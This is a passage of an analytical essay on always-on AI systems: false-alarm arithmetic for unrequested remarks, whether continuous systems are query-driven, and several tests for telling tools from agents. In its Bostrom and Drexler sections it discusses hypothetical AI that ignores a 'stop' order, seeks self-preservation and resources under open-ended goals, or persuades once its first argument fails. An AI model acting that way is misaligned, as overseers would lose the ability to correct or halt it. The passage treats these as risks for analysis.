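Constant video also makes it hard for a model to stay quiet, according to ByteDance Seed. Pauses in speech help show when a reply is due, but video never stops and keeps changing, so almost any second brings something new to mention. Yao, Gu and colleagues saw this effect when they had commercial and open models act as commentators. The models described nearly everything instead of speaking at the key moments. ByteDance reports that SeedRealtime had half as many conversational timing problems as systems that chain separate models together, but it does not report how often SeedRealtime made unwanted remarks.

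Sound poses the same problem. In *Audio Interaction Model* (2026), Xie, Liu and colleagues demonstrate a model that hears a cough and advises the person to take care and drink some water. Two commercial voice models given the same recording did not respond to the cough. Whether the advice is welcome depends on the person and how often they cough. The paper also introduces a benchmark of 644 sounds that comes closest to testing unrequested remarks. The model should respond to sounds that signal danger or a need for help, and ignore harmless ones. The benchmark's designers had to decide which sounds belonged in each group, because there was no user request to go by.

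| System or test | What the user had asked for | What the model had to pick |
|---|---|---|
| VideoLLM-online, Em-Garde, SimplePro | Reports on a named event or subject | The time |
| OmniPro, IPIBench | Reports on a named event or subject | The time |
| JoyAI's 58 cases | Alerts, counts, translation, commentary and so on | Mostly the time |
| Proact-VL | Game commentary or guidance | The time and often the subject |
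| SeedRealtime, museum | A reminder about one exhibit | The time |
| SeedRealtime, coffee beans and ride-hailing sign | At most, general help | The time and the subject |
| The 644 sounds | Apparently nothing specific | Which sounds deserve a response |

Thinking Machines' tests of well-timed speech also involve standing instructions. Em-Garde cannot make an unrequested remark because it derives its cues from the user's request. A user could make a very broad request, such as "warn me about anything dangerous", but the parser would then have to produce cues for every danger in advance.

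### The arithmetic of restraint

Suppose a model decides once a second whether to speak, and wrongly speaks in 0.1% of the decisions where it should stay silent. Over an hour in which it should say nothing, it will make 3.6 unwanted remarks on average. At five decisions a second, the same error rate gives 18.

Even the lower figure can make a standing instruction unreliable. If the water takes ten minutes to boil, a model that decides once per second has 600 chances to announce it too soon. If its mistakes are independent, the probability that it makes at least one is 1 − 0.999⁶⁰⁰, or about 45%.

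Developers can lower the rate of false alarms by raising the threshold for speaking, but then the model misses more real events. An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the misses increase. The model scores each picture by how much it looks like the event, and speaks when the score exceeds the threshold. Scores for ordinary pictures follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Scores for pictures of the event follow a bell curve of the same width with an average of 4, so the two kinds of picture are quite easy to tell apart.

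| Threshold | False-alarm rate | Unwanted remarks an hour, 1 decision a second | Unwanted remarks an hour, 5 decisions a second | Events missed with one look |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.33 | 1% | 36 | 180 | 5% |
| 3.09 | 0.1% | 3.6 | 18 | 18% |
| 3.72 | 0.01% | 0.36 | 1.8 | 39% |
| 4.26 | 0.001% | 0.036 | 0.18 | 60% |

This model has to miss 60% of the events to limit unwanted remarks to one in about 28 hours. Real events often last for several pictures, which gives a model more chances to catch them. Neighbouring pictures look alike, so its mistakes tend to come in bursts, and a filter for repeated answers can remove some of them. A better model helps more. If the average score for the event were 5 instead of 4, the model would miss only 10% of the events at a false-alarm rate of 0.01%.

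Published results show a similar tension, although they come from different models. On the part of OVO-Bench that involves recurring events, VST caught 95% of the events, but only about 10% of its reports were correct. MMDuet2 caught 19%, but 43% of its reports were correct. SimplePro did better than either, catching 74% of the events with 43% of its reports correct.

Training can also push a model too far towards silence. Zheng and colleagues rewarded Em-Garde's request parser for the share of events it caught, multiplied by 1 − λ*r*, where *r* = 1 − 2^(−false triggers ÷ events), so one false trigger per event gives *r* = ½. Scores on OVO-Bench were 27.7 with no penalty (λ = 0), 31.0 with λ = 1, and 19.3 with λ = 1.5. At λ = 1.5, the reward turns negative once false triggers exceed about 1.6 per event, so a parser whose cues often misfire would get a higher reward if they never matched anything.

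The benchmarks are poor at detecting the false alarms that would annoy a household. IPIBench checks only nine seconds around each event, and OmniPro's videos average about three minutes. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce roughly one unwanted remark in every five OmniPro videos, which would barely affect the score. Yao, Gu and colleagues designed a metric that counts a false alarm as one tenth as bad as a missed event. A model that caught the only event in a video and raised ten false alarms would score 50% on this metric, compared with 17% on ordinary F1.

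Rare events make the problem worse. Suppose a kitchen camera runs for 12 hours a day and a toddler gets dangerously close to the stove once a week. At one decision a second, the model makes about 302,000 decisions a week. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the parents would hear about 300 false warnings for every real danger, and would probably switch the system off. At 0.001% they would hear about three a week, but in the simple calculation above, the model would have a 60% chance of missing the toddler if it made only one decision while the toddler was in danger.

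## Where is the query in a system that never waits for one?

The parents with the kitchen camera asked once for a warning, and the model then made about 302,000 decisions a week without further instructions from them. If the camera is still a query-driven tool, its query could be the parents' request, the moment they switched the camera on, or each picture the software passes to the model. Choosing between these is easier after looking at what an ordinary query does.

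### Four jobs of one request

When somebody asks Google Maps for a route, that single request does four jobs:

1. It starts the computation. Until then, the program computes no route.
2. It says what the person wants, such as a route to the airport that avoids motorways.
3. It marks where the work ends. Once the route is on the screen, the program has nothing left to do.
4. It leaves the use of the answer to the person, who can follow the route, change it or ignore it.

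For short, these are the start, the content, the end and the use. This division is specific to this reference, and other writers might use a different one.

Writers on AI safety have mostly focused on how a system's answers are used. *Thinking Inside the Box*, an article on controlling a superintelligent machine, defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". Queries also protect people by determining when computation starts and ends. If only a person can start the computation, a forgotten program does nothing. If a request has an end, a mistake in it stops having new effects without anyone intervening.

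A continuous system still has the start that a query provides if a person sets the computation going, and the content if it computes with what a person asked for. It still has the end if the work finishes without anybody stopping it, and the use if a person can still decide what to do with the output. There are at least four places to look for a query that would do these jobs.

### Every tick is a query

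In some of these systems, the software sends the model queries at fixed intervals. In the voice model from Thinking Machines, the user's device sends each 200-millisecond slice of sound or video to the server as a separate request, so a ten-minute call consists of 3,000 requests. The device keeps sending five a second even if the user leaves the room. SimplePro's software prompts its camera model every second, and the model would do the same computation if a person typed the prompt.

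Each of the voice model's requests depends on the earlier ones, though, because a slice from the middle of a word would mean very little without the slices before it. Most software for running language models also handles tiny, frequent requests badly, because each one brings some fixed overhead. Thinking Machines therefore has its server append every slice to one sequence, which stays in the graphics processor's memory between requests.

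The neural network that shaped the plasma on the TCV tokamak fits this reading much better, because it had no memory of earlier ticks. If a tick counts as a query, the network was strictly query-driven, at 10,000 queries a second.

No person decides anything at a tick. A clock starts the computation at a fixed rate, whether or not anybody wants the result, and on TCV the result went straight to the power supplies.

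Whoever starts the clock could be said to make all its requests, just as somebody who sets up a monthly bank payment makes every payment without pressing a button each month. This is a reasonable account of who is responsible for the system, but it doesn't support Karnofsky's argument for tools, which depended on a person reading each answer, noticing mistakes and correcting them before the next request. A bank customer has a month to look at a statement, while the TCV network left 100 microseconds between requests.

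A better defence doesn't need a person. Bengio and colleagues want each query to go to a fresh instance, so that no hidden goal can persist from one query to the next. This works just as well when a program sends the query, as it will in LawZero's first products. A system whose ticks are truly separate would keep this benefit at any speed.

Few continuous systems compute each output from the current input alone. A PID controller stores recent errors, and a full-duplex model computes each output from the whole conversation so far. A basic vision-language-action model comes close, since it needs only the latest observation and the instruction, but real-time chunking feeds part of the old plan into the new one. Engineers add this memory because the systems work worse without it.

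### The whole session is one query

Another reading is that the query is the act of starting the system, such as tapping the Voice button or switching on a robot, and everything that follows is the answer. That answer may be long, for example a humanoid's 3.6 million sets of joint targets in five hours, but length alone doesn't disqualify it. This reading has an advantage over the first, because a person does start the computation.

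Computer scientists found decades ago that programs like these need a different kind of description. *On the Development of Reactive Systems* (Harel and Pnueli, 1985) identified a broad class of "reactive" systems whose behaviour was especially hard to describe. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) defines these as systems whose main role is to maintain an interaction with their surroundings instead of producing a final result. Its examples include operating systems and programs that control industrial plants.

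Anyone can judge an ordinary program by looking at its result when it stops. For a reactive program, Manna and Pnueli look at the whole sequence of states it passes through, and they sort requirements by how often something good has to be true in that sequence. A heating system could have a requirement of each kind:

| Something good holds | Their name for the requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
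| Always | Safety | The water in the boiler stays below 85 degrees |
| At least once | Guarantee | The boiler lights |
| Again and again, without end | Recurrence | The thermostat takes another reading |
| From some moment on | Persistence | The room reaches its target band and stays there |

"Safety" has a narrower meaning here than in "AI safety". A homeowner can find out that the heating has broken the first requirement, but can never confirm that the heating will always meet it. They can confirm that the heating has met the second, but if it hasn't yet, they can never rule out that it will. No finite record can settle whether the heating meets either of the last two. A person who asked for a route can look at the screen and see whether they got one, but the owner of a heating system can never make the same kind of check.

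Manna and Pnueli cover both kinds of program in one theory by treating every run as infinite. If a program stops, its last state is taken to repeat forever. A session and a query can therefore share a framework, but the query is the special case, whereas calling a session a long query makes the session the special case instead.

A second difficulty concerns the content of the query. A query is complete before the computation starts, so the answer is some function *f*(*x*) of a known input *x*. In a session, the output at tick *t* depends on all the inputs so far, *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, and the next input depends partly on earlier outputs, because the room has warmed up or the user has replied. The tap on the Voice button determines almost none of these inputs, since the person tapping it hasn't asked for anything yet.

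The best answer to both objections is that people have real control because they choose whether to start a session and can end it. An owner who switches on a humanoid is choosing a whole pattern of behaviour, which they may know well from earlier sessions. Ending a session is in one way a stronger power than anything a person can do with a query, since it prevents all later outputs at once.

But unlike a query, a session doesn't end on its own. Somebody has to be there to notice a problem and act. A forgotten thermostat heats an empty house all winter, whereas a forgotten map page stops computing routes. Designers can make sessions end automatically, as Google apparently did with the Gemini app, which ended the call when nobody spoke for a while. That limits the harm from a forgotten call but makes the app useless for watching a pan.

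Ending a session can also cause damage, because a walking robot falls when its power goes off and a plasma keeps changing when the commands stop.

### The instruction is the query

The instruction "Load the dishwasher" looks much more like an ordinary query. Someone gives it, the robot starts, and the robot finishes when the dishwasher is full.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), a book on AI far more capable than people, Bostrom distinguishes a *genie* from a *sovereign*. A genie carries out a high-level command and then pauses until the next one, while a sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world towards broad and possibly very distant objectives. By these definitions, a robot that loads the dishwasher when told to and then waits for the next command is a weak genie.

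A robot told to "load the dishwasher" responds by loading it, so there is no separate answer for a person to use. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence could instead produce a blueprint for people to inspect and carry out themselves, and that the speed and convenience of leaving people out "seems hardly worth" the loss of containment. The operators of Google's data centres had such blueprints, in the form of recommended settings, but came to the opposite view about their far weaker system.

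Whether the instruction has an end depends on its wording. Arbital's page *Task-directed AGI*, about a form of artificial general intelligence that it equates with Bostrom's genie, requires each order to be *limited in scope*. The machine must be able to finish the task with bounded effort, within a limited region of space and time, and must not rate the result higher and higher as it puts in more work. An AI asked to paint one car pink should paint one car and stop. "Load the dishwasher" meets this requirement, but "Keep the kitchen clean" does not, because a kitchen can always be a little cleaner and will get dirty again.

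Even when an instruction has a definite end, something must detect that the work is done. A basic robot policy can't, so it keeps computing movements until a person or another program removes the instruction. In Xiaomi's staff flat, the planning program on top of the model did this.

Bostrom says that the difference between genies and sovereigns is "not as deep as it might at first glance appear", and Katja Grace's reading-group notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence 15*, call the line between them "fine". He argues that a sovereign whose only goal was to follow the spirit of the commands people would have given to a genie would behave just like a genie. And if a genie were clever enough to predict the next command, there would seem to be little point in making it wait.

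Two commenters on the Arbital page debated a machine built on this idea, a "pseudo-genie". Whenever an ordinary genie would consult a person, the pseudo-genie does so only with a small probability, and otherwise predicts the person's answer and acts on it. Its proposer argued that it would fail catastrophically only if it predicted wrongly or if the ordinary genie would have failed too. He also thought that a genie that needed people for every medium-term or long-term decision would soon become impractical. His opponent replied that predicting people well enough is very hard, and that a cautious genie might make a burrito safely without knowing what people think of the long-term effects of burrito-making AI.

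A full-duplex voice model works like a very limited pseudo-genie, because it keeps predicting, from everything it has heard, whether the user would want it to speak. In tests by Peng and colleagues, these predictions were poor, and models often started talking after only a short pause.

This is also the best reply to Bostrom. His argument concerns machines that would be very good at guessing what people want. As long as the guesses are bad, a machine that waits for its next command is safer than one that doesn't, and the genie is worth keeping as a separate kind. (Grace's notes point out the price, which is that somebody has to be there to give the commands.)

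The reply doesn't provide a way to tell when a system stops being a genie. "Put this cup in the dishwasher" covers a few seconds of work, and "tidy the flat" might cover Xiaomi's 50 tasks. "Run the shop" would cover everything the six robots in Shanghai did in their 24 hours and much more. Each broader command leaves more decisions to the machine. A reader who commented on Grace's notes classed industrial robots as genies and self-driving cars as sovereigns. Yet a driverless taxi takes a destination, drives there and waits for the next passenger, which is almost exactly what Bostrom says a genie does. The taxi is a genie if we classify it by trip, but it begins to resemble a sovereign if we classify it by what happens on the road, where it steers, brakes and yields for half an hour without an order from anyone.

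Bostrom calls the owner's ability to order the genie to stop a "largely illusory" advantage, because the order works only when the failure is harmless enough. If carrying out the first command has become the genie's own final goal, it will disregard the second. A policy that turns images into the next second of movement shows no sign of such a goal. But today's voice models have a smaller version of the problem. They have to interpret a spoken "stop" and may take it for background talk or a murmur of agreement, whereas ending the call doesn't depend on the model.

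### A standing instruction is a query answered late

Suppose a user points a phone at the floor and says, "Please count how many pushups I do." According to Thinking Machines, a typical commercial voice service might reply "Sure thing!" and then stay silent, because it is waiting for a spoken cue that never comes. It has treated the request as an ordinary query and answered it, but to count the pushups it has to keep acting on the request after that first reply.

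Database researchers have called a request like this a *continuous query* for more than thirty years. *Continuous queries over append-only databases*, by Terry, Goldberg and colleagues, described Tapestry, a system at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center that filtered email and bulletin-board messages. A user could issue a "permanent query" and receive a notice whenever new data matched it. *Continuous Queries over Data Streams* (Babu and Widom, 2001) gives the definition that fits best here. A continuous query is issued once and then runs continuously, while a *one-time query* runs once, to completion, over the data that exist at that moment.

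In one example, from an internet provider, software adds up the size of all the packets that crossed a main link each minute and notifies the operator if the total exceeds a set threshold. The operator wrote the query and will read the alert, so the query still has content and a use. The operator can remove the query at any time, but it has no stopping condition of its own.

*Aurora* (Abadi, Carney and colleagues, 2003) describes a database built for monitoring. An ordinary database management system (DBMS) stores data and does nothing until a person queries it, an arrangement the paper calls "human-active, DBMS-passive". A monitoring system reverses these roles. In a chemical plant, for instance, the software should alert an operator if one sensor reads too high, or if another has gone out of range more than twice in 24 hours. Even a query about past data keeps running in Aurora. If an engineer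 attaches a new query to a stream whose last two hours are in storage, the system processes those two hours and then continues with new data until somebody disconnects the query.

Babu and Widom show that software can answer a query that never finishes in several ways. It can keep the full answer up to date, but for some queries that answer grows without limit. It can also send each new item of the answer and then forget it. If an item later turns out to be wrong, as when a running total changes, the software has to withdraw or correct what it sent.

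There is therefore precedent for calling a standing instruction a query, and the case is stronger when the instruction concerns a single event. "Tell me when the water boils" states what the user wants, ends when the water boils, and leaves the user to deal with the pan. In a design like Em-Garde, it also starts the monitoring, because the software has no cues to look for until the user gives the instruction.

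The comparison with databases leaves out the chance that a model misjudges what it sees. The operator's query determines when to send an alert, because a packet total either exceeds the threshold or it doesn't. A learned model watching for water to boil has to judge every picture, and each time it might answer too soon. If a person asks "Is it boiling now?" instead, the model has only one chance to be wrong.

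Silence is also ambiguous. After eight minutes of it, the cook can't tell whether the water is still heating, the model missed the bubbles, or the app has crashed. With an ordinary query, no answer means that something has gone wrong.

Both problems have partial remedies. A user can ask whether the assistant is still watching, or the software can show a light while it runs. Premature answers do little harm if a person checks each one, which takes only a glance at the pan. These remedies work well for a cook in the next room but less well for a parent, whose main fear is a missed alarm and who has no reason to check during the silence.

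### Which jobs survive

The table applies each reading to four systems, using the same tests as before.

| System | Every tick is a query | The session is one query | The instruction is the query | A standing instruction is a query answered late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat set to 20 degrees | Content, end | Start | Content | Content |
| Robot loading a dishwasher | Content, end | Start | Start, content, end | Content, if the order is to load it whenever dishes appear |
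| Voice call | End, use | Start, use | Content, end, use | Content, use |
| Camera watching a pan | Content, end, use | Start, use | Start, content, end, use | Start, content, end, use |

The thermostat and the robot keep the content at every tick because the software includes the target temperature or the instruction in each computation. A fifth of a second of speech is rarely enough to convey what the speaker wants. For the camera, the last two columns agree because its only instruction is a standing one. It loses the start if it was already running when the user spoke, as in a video call, and it loses the end if the user asks for a warning every time something happens. The robot keeps the end only if something signals to it that the dishwasher is full.

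The voice call keeps the use because its output is mostly words, which a listener can ignore, although nobody can take back an interruption. It loses the use when the model calls a tool that changes something, such as one that sends a message.

However the query is defined, no person decides how to use the output of the thermostat or the robot, because the output goes directly to the motor. Treating the session or the instruction as the query, instead of each tick, can restore the start or the end, but not that decision.

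The readings also conflict less than they seem to. In Google Maps, one act does all four jobs. In a house, the installer started the thermostat, someone used the dial to set the temperature they wanted, and nothing marks the end. For a humanoid, the owner flips a switch, somebody gives the instruction, and the battery limits how long it runs. When the jobs are separated, people can keep some of them and lose others. This is hard to see if we ask only whether the system is query-driven.

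### How far the notion stretches

If every tick counts as a query, then everything that runs on a computer clock is query-driven, including motor controllers and the software in a cruise missile. If starting the session counts as the query, nearly every machine is query-driven, because somebody switched it on. Both readings describe something true, but under them "it only acts when queried" means only that the system has a clock or an on switch, which doesn't distinguish safe systems from dangerous ones.

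If we treat an instruction as the query, a robot that chooses its own jobs all day without orders is not query-driven. Neither is a robot whose only order is to look after the shop, although the boundary there is a matter of degree. This interpretation is most useful for small orders with a clear finish, after which the robot does nothing until it gets another instruction.

Treating a standing instruction as the query leaves out remarks that nobody requested. SeedRealtime's reminder in the museum answered a request, but its advice about the unground coffee beans didn't, even though the same model produced both in the same way. A broad instruction also blurs the line between requested and unrequested remarks. If a user has said "warn me about anything dangerous", almost any warning counts as an answer, and the model decides what to respond to as well as when.

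The notion of a query therefore applies as long as a person's request settles what the system will do and when it will be finished. That covers a camera that reports one event and a robot with one bounded job, although nobody can check the robot's answer before it acts. It doesn't cover a thermostat or a plasma controller, which has to keep running to do its job. Bostrom's examples of the ordinary software that makes people want a tool AI are a virtual assistant and a flight control system. The flight control system reads its sensors and adjusts the rudder and other control surfaces for the whole flight, without waiting for a question.

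## If not by queries, how can a tool be told from an agent?

Cruise control adjusts a car's throttle for as long as it is on, and a hearing aid processes sound all day. Neither waits for a request, yet almost everyone would call them tools, so running continuously can't be what makes a system an agent.

Writers on AI have proposed other ways to tell tools from agents, and four are specific enough to apply to the same three systems. The first system is a plant controller like the cooling system that Luo and colleagues tested, which picks new settings every five minutes and retrains every day. The second is a household robot that loads the dishwasher when somebody tells it to. The third is an always-on assistant, a full-duplex voice model that passes hard questions to a background model and can use tools, such as to send a message.

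### Show the best action, or carry it out

Karnofsky wrote out the difference between a tool and an agent as two short sets of instructions. In both, the program first calculates which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given its existing data *D*. A tool then summarises the calculation for its user, including what *A* is, what it would probably lead to, and which other actions scored well. An agent's second step is "Execute Action A."

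This test doesn't depend on who starts the calculation. In the LessWrong discussion of the passage, titled *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, the comment *What exactly is the difference between a "tool" and an "agent"* illustrates this by supposing that both kinds of AI wait passively for instructions. When the user says "Take me to my house", the agent goes there. When the user asks for the quickest route, the tool reports one. An agent can therefore be query-driven. A tool can also run continuously, like a dashboard that keeps updating the most economical speed but leaves the pedal to the driver.

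The cooling controller and the robot both carry out their actions, so both are agents. A thermostat seems to be one too, since it switches the boiler on instead of recommending it. Karnofsky's defenders could reply that a thermostat skips the first step, because it follows a fixed rule and never compares possible actions. They could also cite his warning that one can fit a utility function to any set of actions, including those of Google Maps. But this reply makes the thermostat neither a tool nor an agent, which is odd for something so ordinary. If we count the designer's calculation as the first step, then cruise control and hearing aids are agents too.

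Karnofsky's own example suggests that the assistant is closer to an agent than a tool, even though most of its output is information. He described Watson, the IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, as having run there in "agent mode". As a tool, it would have displayed its top candidate answers with their scores, without speaking any of them. An assistant that chooses one sentence and when to say it aloud is more like Watson in agent mode.

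Karnofsky thought that whenever the calculation was a separate piece of the program, programmers could choose whether the second step reported the result or acted on it. Google's engineers did both with data-centre cooling, first building a system that gave advice and then one that controlled the cooling directly. The robot is harder to turn into a tool because its policy generates a second of movement without scoring any alternatives, and its owner couldn't interpret a screen full of joint positions.

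He also allowed that a tool might have a small, predetermined set of safe actions for collecting data, and that people could gradually stop reviewing particular kinds of proposal once these had clearly worked as intended. He was writing only about data collection, but the same reasoning could apply to operating a valve. In that case the cooling controller is a tool whose proposals people have stopped reviewing, and the test no longer distinguishes it from an agent.

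There is also pressure to drop the reviews. *Tools want to become agents* argues that a tool asked for the best plan using its owner's resources will count itself among them. It may be uniquely good at the job, so the best plan could be to let it run things. Google's operators came to a similar view about their cooling system.

### Bounded results, resources and time

Drexler (2019) distinguished tools from agents differently in *Reframing Superintelligence*. He expected even very advanced AI to consist mostly of *services*, systems that perform tasks for people. Developers typically optimise a service "to deliver bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times". His model case is machine translation, which may take very broad knowledge of the world, but each task ends when the translation is delivered.

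A service can act in the world, and some services are agents. Drexler wanted to avoid agents with open-ended goals. Almost any goal that extends indefinitely into the future gives a system reasons to preserve itself, gather resources and become more capable, because these help with nearly everything. A system with a short task has little reason to do these things, however intelligent it is.

Loading the dishwasher is clearly a service, since it has a definite end and takes one machine. A cooling controller's results and resources are also bounded, by its limits and by the equipment it can reach. Whether its time is bounded is less clear, because it never finishes, and neither does a robot whose owner renews its eight-hour shift every morning for ten years.

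Whether a renewable shift is bounded depends on how far ahead the system optimises. A cooling controller that minimises energy use over the next hour may make about 105,000 choices a year, but none depends on anything more than an hour away, so the controller gains nothing by preparing for next month. It is still a service in the sense that matters to Drexler. Likewise, a factory robot scored only on the parts in the rack at five o'clock has no reason to save its battery for the next day.

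The horizon can lengthen without anybody intending it. A robot that keeps notes from one shift to the next can start something on Monday that brings a benefit on Thursday. If its makers keep whichever version did best over a whole year, they favour choices that bring benefits in later shifts, however the work is scheduled. Luo and colleagues' controller already does something similar on purpose when it tries an uncertain setting, because the benefit arrives only after the next day's retraining. This is harmless in a cooling plant, but it means that a five-minute decision can be made for the sake of a later benefit.

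Who renews the shift also matters, because a supervisor who has to restart the robot each morning can decide not to. If a program restarts it automatically, the horizon is just as short, but the supervisor no longer makes that decision each day.

The assistant is a service if it gives one reminder or answers during one call. It is no longer a service when it has a lasting memory and an aim that is never completed, such as keeping its user healthy.

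Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, accepted that many separate services can be bounded but doubted that their combination would be. Something has to choose which service does what. To carry out and monitor complex plans, this overseer would probably need episodes of any length and a broad understanding of the world. In a household, for example, it would be a program that directs the dishwashing robot, the laundry and the shopping over several weeks. Ngo also expected pressure to remove people from such systems. When a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategic advice or another's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive, and it might give the merged system a goal like maximising shareholder value.

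Ngo guessed that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether such a system could compete with a unified one, because Ngo thinks many complex tasks don't split neatly into parts.

### Autonomy, generality and intelligence together

Some people care less about the word "agent" than about which systems are too dangerous to build. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that the danger lies in systems that combine autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). Tool AI is any system that does not combine all three and stays under human control. A bot that bids in auctions is among the least worrying systems, because it is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Tools can still be dangerous, and Aguirre contrasts the danger of a chainsaw with that of a pet tiger.

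Cruise control is then a tool for a sensible reason, which is that it does one thing. The test also comes with definitions, in a proposal for regulation:

- Strong autonomy means that a system can perform many-step tasks or complex real-world actions without significant human oversight, or that somebody could easily make it do so. Robots and self-driving cars have it.
- Strong generality means a wide scope, including tasks for which nobody specifically trained the system. GPT-4 has it and self-driving cars don't.
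- Strong intelligence means matching human experts at the tasks the system does best. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has it, and Siri doesn't.

The cooling controller fares worse under these definitions than under the general idea. It works without oversight, and it used less energy than the conventional controller in both test buildings, so it arguably matches experts at its one task. That gives it two of the three properties in strong form. In Aguirre's scheme, developers of such a system would have to register it, make a documented case that the risk of major harm is low, and submit to independent audits. The liability rules are milder, since its narrowness alone exempts it from the strictest form. Aguirre would probably also say that running a cooling plant is hardly a cognitive task.

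The robot is autonomous, but for now it is neither expert nor very general. It may have to become more general to be reliable. Aguirre observes in a footnote that self-driving is nominally a narrow task, but that making it reliable enough takes extensive knowledge of the real world. A kitchen robot has the same problem, because it has to deal with children, pets and glasses left on the floor. Aguirre concedes in another footnote that pushing hard on any one property tends to raise the others. A company that only wanted a dependable dishwashing robot could therefore end up building something close to a general one.

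The assistant comes closest to the intersection of autonomy, generality and intelligence, although it has no body. Aguirre already counted OpenAI's o3 model as strongly intelligent in early 2025, so a current background model easily qualifies, and it is also general. The definition includes systems that somebody could easily make autonomous, so the assistant would probably meet the autonomy condition if it had access to its user's email and bank account.

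Aguirre allows a tool to act alone if its developers guarantee limits on what it can do, a condition the other tests lack. Such a guarantee consists of a number, such as the probability of a given failure, and a reason to believe it. Plant engineers would find this familiar, but nobody can yet supply such a number for a robot that takes orders in ordinary language.

### Would it choose differently if its actions had different effects?

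*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A stone that happens to fit a pipe and block it is not an agent, because it has no policy to adapt. A company that sets the most profitable price probably is one, because it would set a different price if its customers reacted differently.

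Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and slides the opposite way the rest of the time. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it heads left, 0.30. If the ice gets worse, so that the mouse slides the wrong way three times in four, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that has enough trials to notice will start heading left.

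The experimenter has to change the ice permanently and let the mouse learn, because pushing the mouse once, after it has settled on a habit, doesn't show whether the habit would change. Kenton and colleagues therefore separate ordinary events, such as where the mouse is now, from *mechanisms*, such as how slippery the floor is or what rule the mouse follows. A variable is a decision made by an agent if its mechanism changes in response to the mechanisms around it.

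If a thermostat is connected to a device that cools the room instead of heating it, the thermostat keeps the device on as the room gets colder. An existing thermostat never adapts, so it isn't an agent. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses this definition and calls a thermostat merely reactive, since what it "knows" about heating is implicit in its design. The same goes for a PID controller and for the network that shaped the plasma in the TCV tokamak, since that network no longer learned once it was running.

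But if the designers had known about the cooler, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat together with its creation process is an agent. They similarly argue that a reinforcement learning policy usually isn't an agent after training, because it can no longer change, but that the training process is.

Kenton and colleagues think that adaptation during training alone should often count when the purpose is to detect goal-directed behaviour, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them. This works better for learned systems than for thermostats. People take part in making every manufactured object, so including that process would make even a doorstop part of an agent, and the only goals to be found would be the designers'. In training, however, an algorithm adapts the system to a measured reward,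 which may differ from what the designers wanted. One therefore has to look at a robot's training to find out what its behaviour aims at, and at the robot itself to find out whether it will discover a new way round an obstacle while running.

The household robot with a frozen policy is mostly not an agent by the second standard. It can pull out a jammed plate and try again, but only because the same policy responds to a new picture. If the motors of its left and right hands were swapped, it would probably flail until somebody retrained it. The cooling controller's learned model updates every day. If a valve began to work backwards, the new data would change the model's predictions and then the controller's choices, so the controller is an agent, though it takes a day or more to adapt.

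The assistant probably passes this test without any retraining. Kenton and colleagues point out that people are easy to classify as agents because we can tell them how things have changed. The same is true of a capable language model. If it is told that the smart-home system has swapped "on" and "off", it can send the opposite command in its next sentence.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) shares two authors with the earlier paper and replaces its yes or no with a quantity. The quantity is how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. If a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction that assumes cheese is its goal has an average log-probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese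 scores 0.69, the highest possible score for a single choice between two options.

This measure is awkward for continuous systems because its maximum grows with every decision. A thermostat that chooses between on and off once a minute could score up to about 998 in a day, far more than the mouse, because it runs all day. A fair comparison would need a score per decision. The measure also covers only how a system behaves in its usual surroundings, so a thermostat can score well without being able to adapt. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the surroundings, as the earlier test does, might separate true goals from accidental ones. Their experiments used a small grid world, and they warn that larger problems may take too much computation.

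### Where the tests disagree

| Test | Plant controller | Household robot | Always-on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky: does it execute its choice or show it? | Executes, so an agent | Executes, so an agent | Agent when it sends messages, and arguably when it chooses what to say |
| Drexler: are its results, resources and time bounded? | Yes, if its choices look only a short way ahead | Yes for one load of dishes, no for keeping the house clean | Yes for one call, no for an open-ended aim |
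| Aguirre: how many strong properties? | Arguably two | One, perhaps two later | Two, or three with access to accounts |
| Kenton: would it adapt to different effects? | Yes if it keeps retraining, no if its rule is fixed | Mostly only in training | Probably, if somebody describes the change |

The two tests rank the robot and the assistant in opposite orders. By Karnofsky's test the robot is more of an agent, because it moves things and nobody sees its choices first. By the causal test the assistant is more of an agent, although it may only talk. Both results are reasonable, because the two systems can go wrong in different ways. A robot with a frozen policy can break a glass or someone's finger, but it won't invent a new method when the old one fails. An assistant can't touch anybody, but if its training had left it with a bad goal, it could try another argument after the first one failed.

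Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such disagreements have no final answer. By a common account, an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system has any of these properties depends on prior choices by the observer. Even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees fits the goal "set the temperature to 20°". A fixed policy is adaptive if any change in its output counts as adaptation, but not if the policy itself has to change. Their argument is philosophical and they leave a formal proof to later work, but Kenton and colleagues concede much of it. The results of Kenton and colleagues' own method depend on which variables the modeller includes.

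The thermostat is a common example in this literature because intuitions about it are fairly firm, while definitions of agency are not. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that most people wouldn't call it a true agent, since it only reacts. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) calls it a delegated system, with a set point but no way to judge whether a reading matters, and gives it partial credit for sensing the effect of its own switching.

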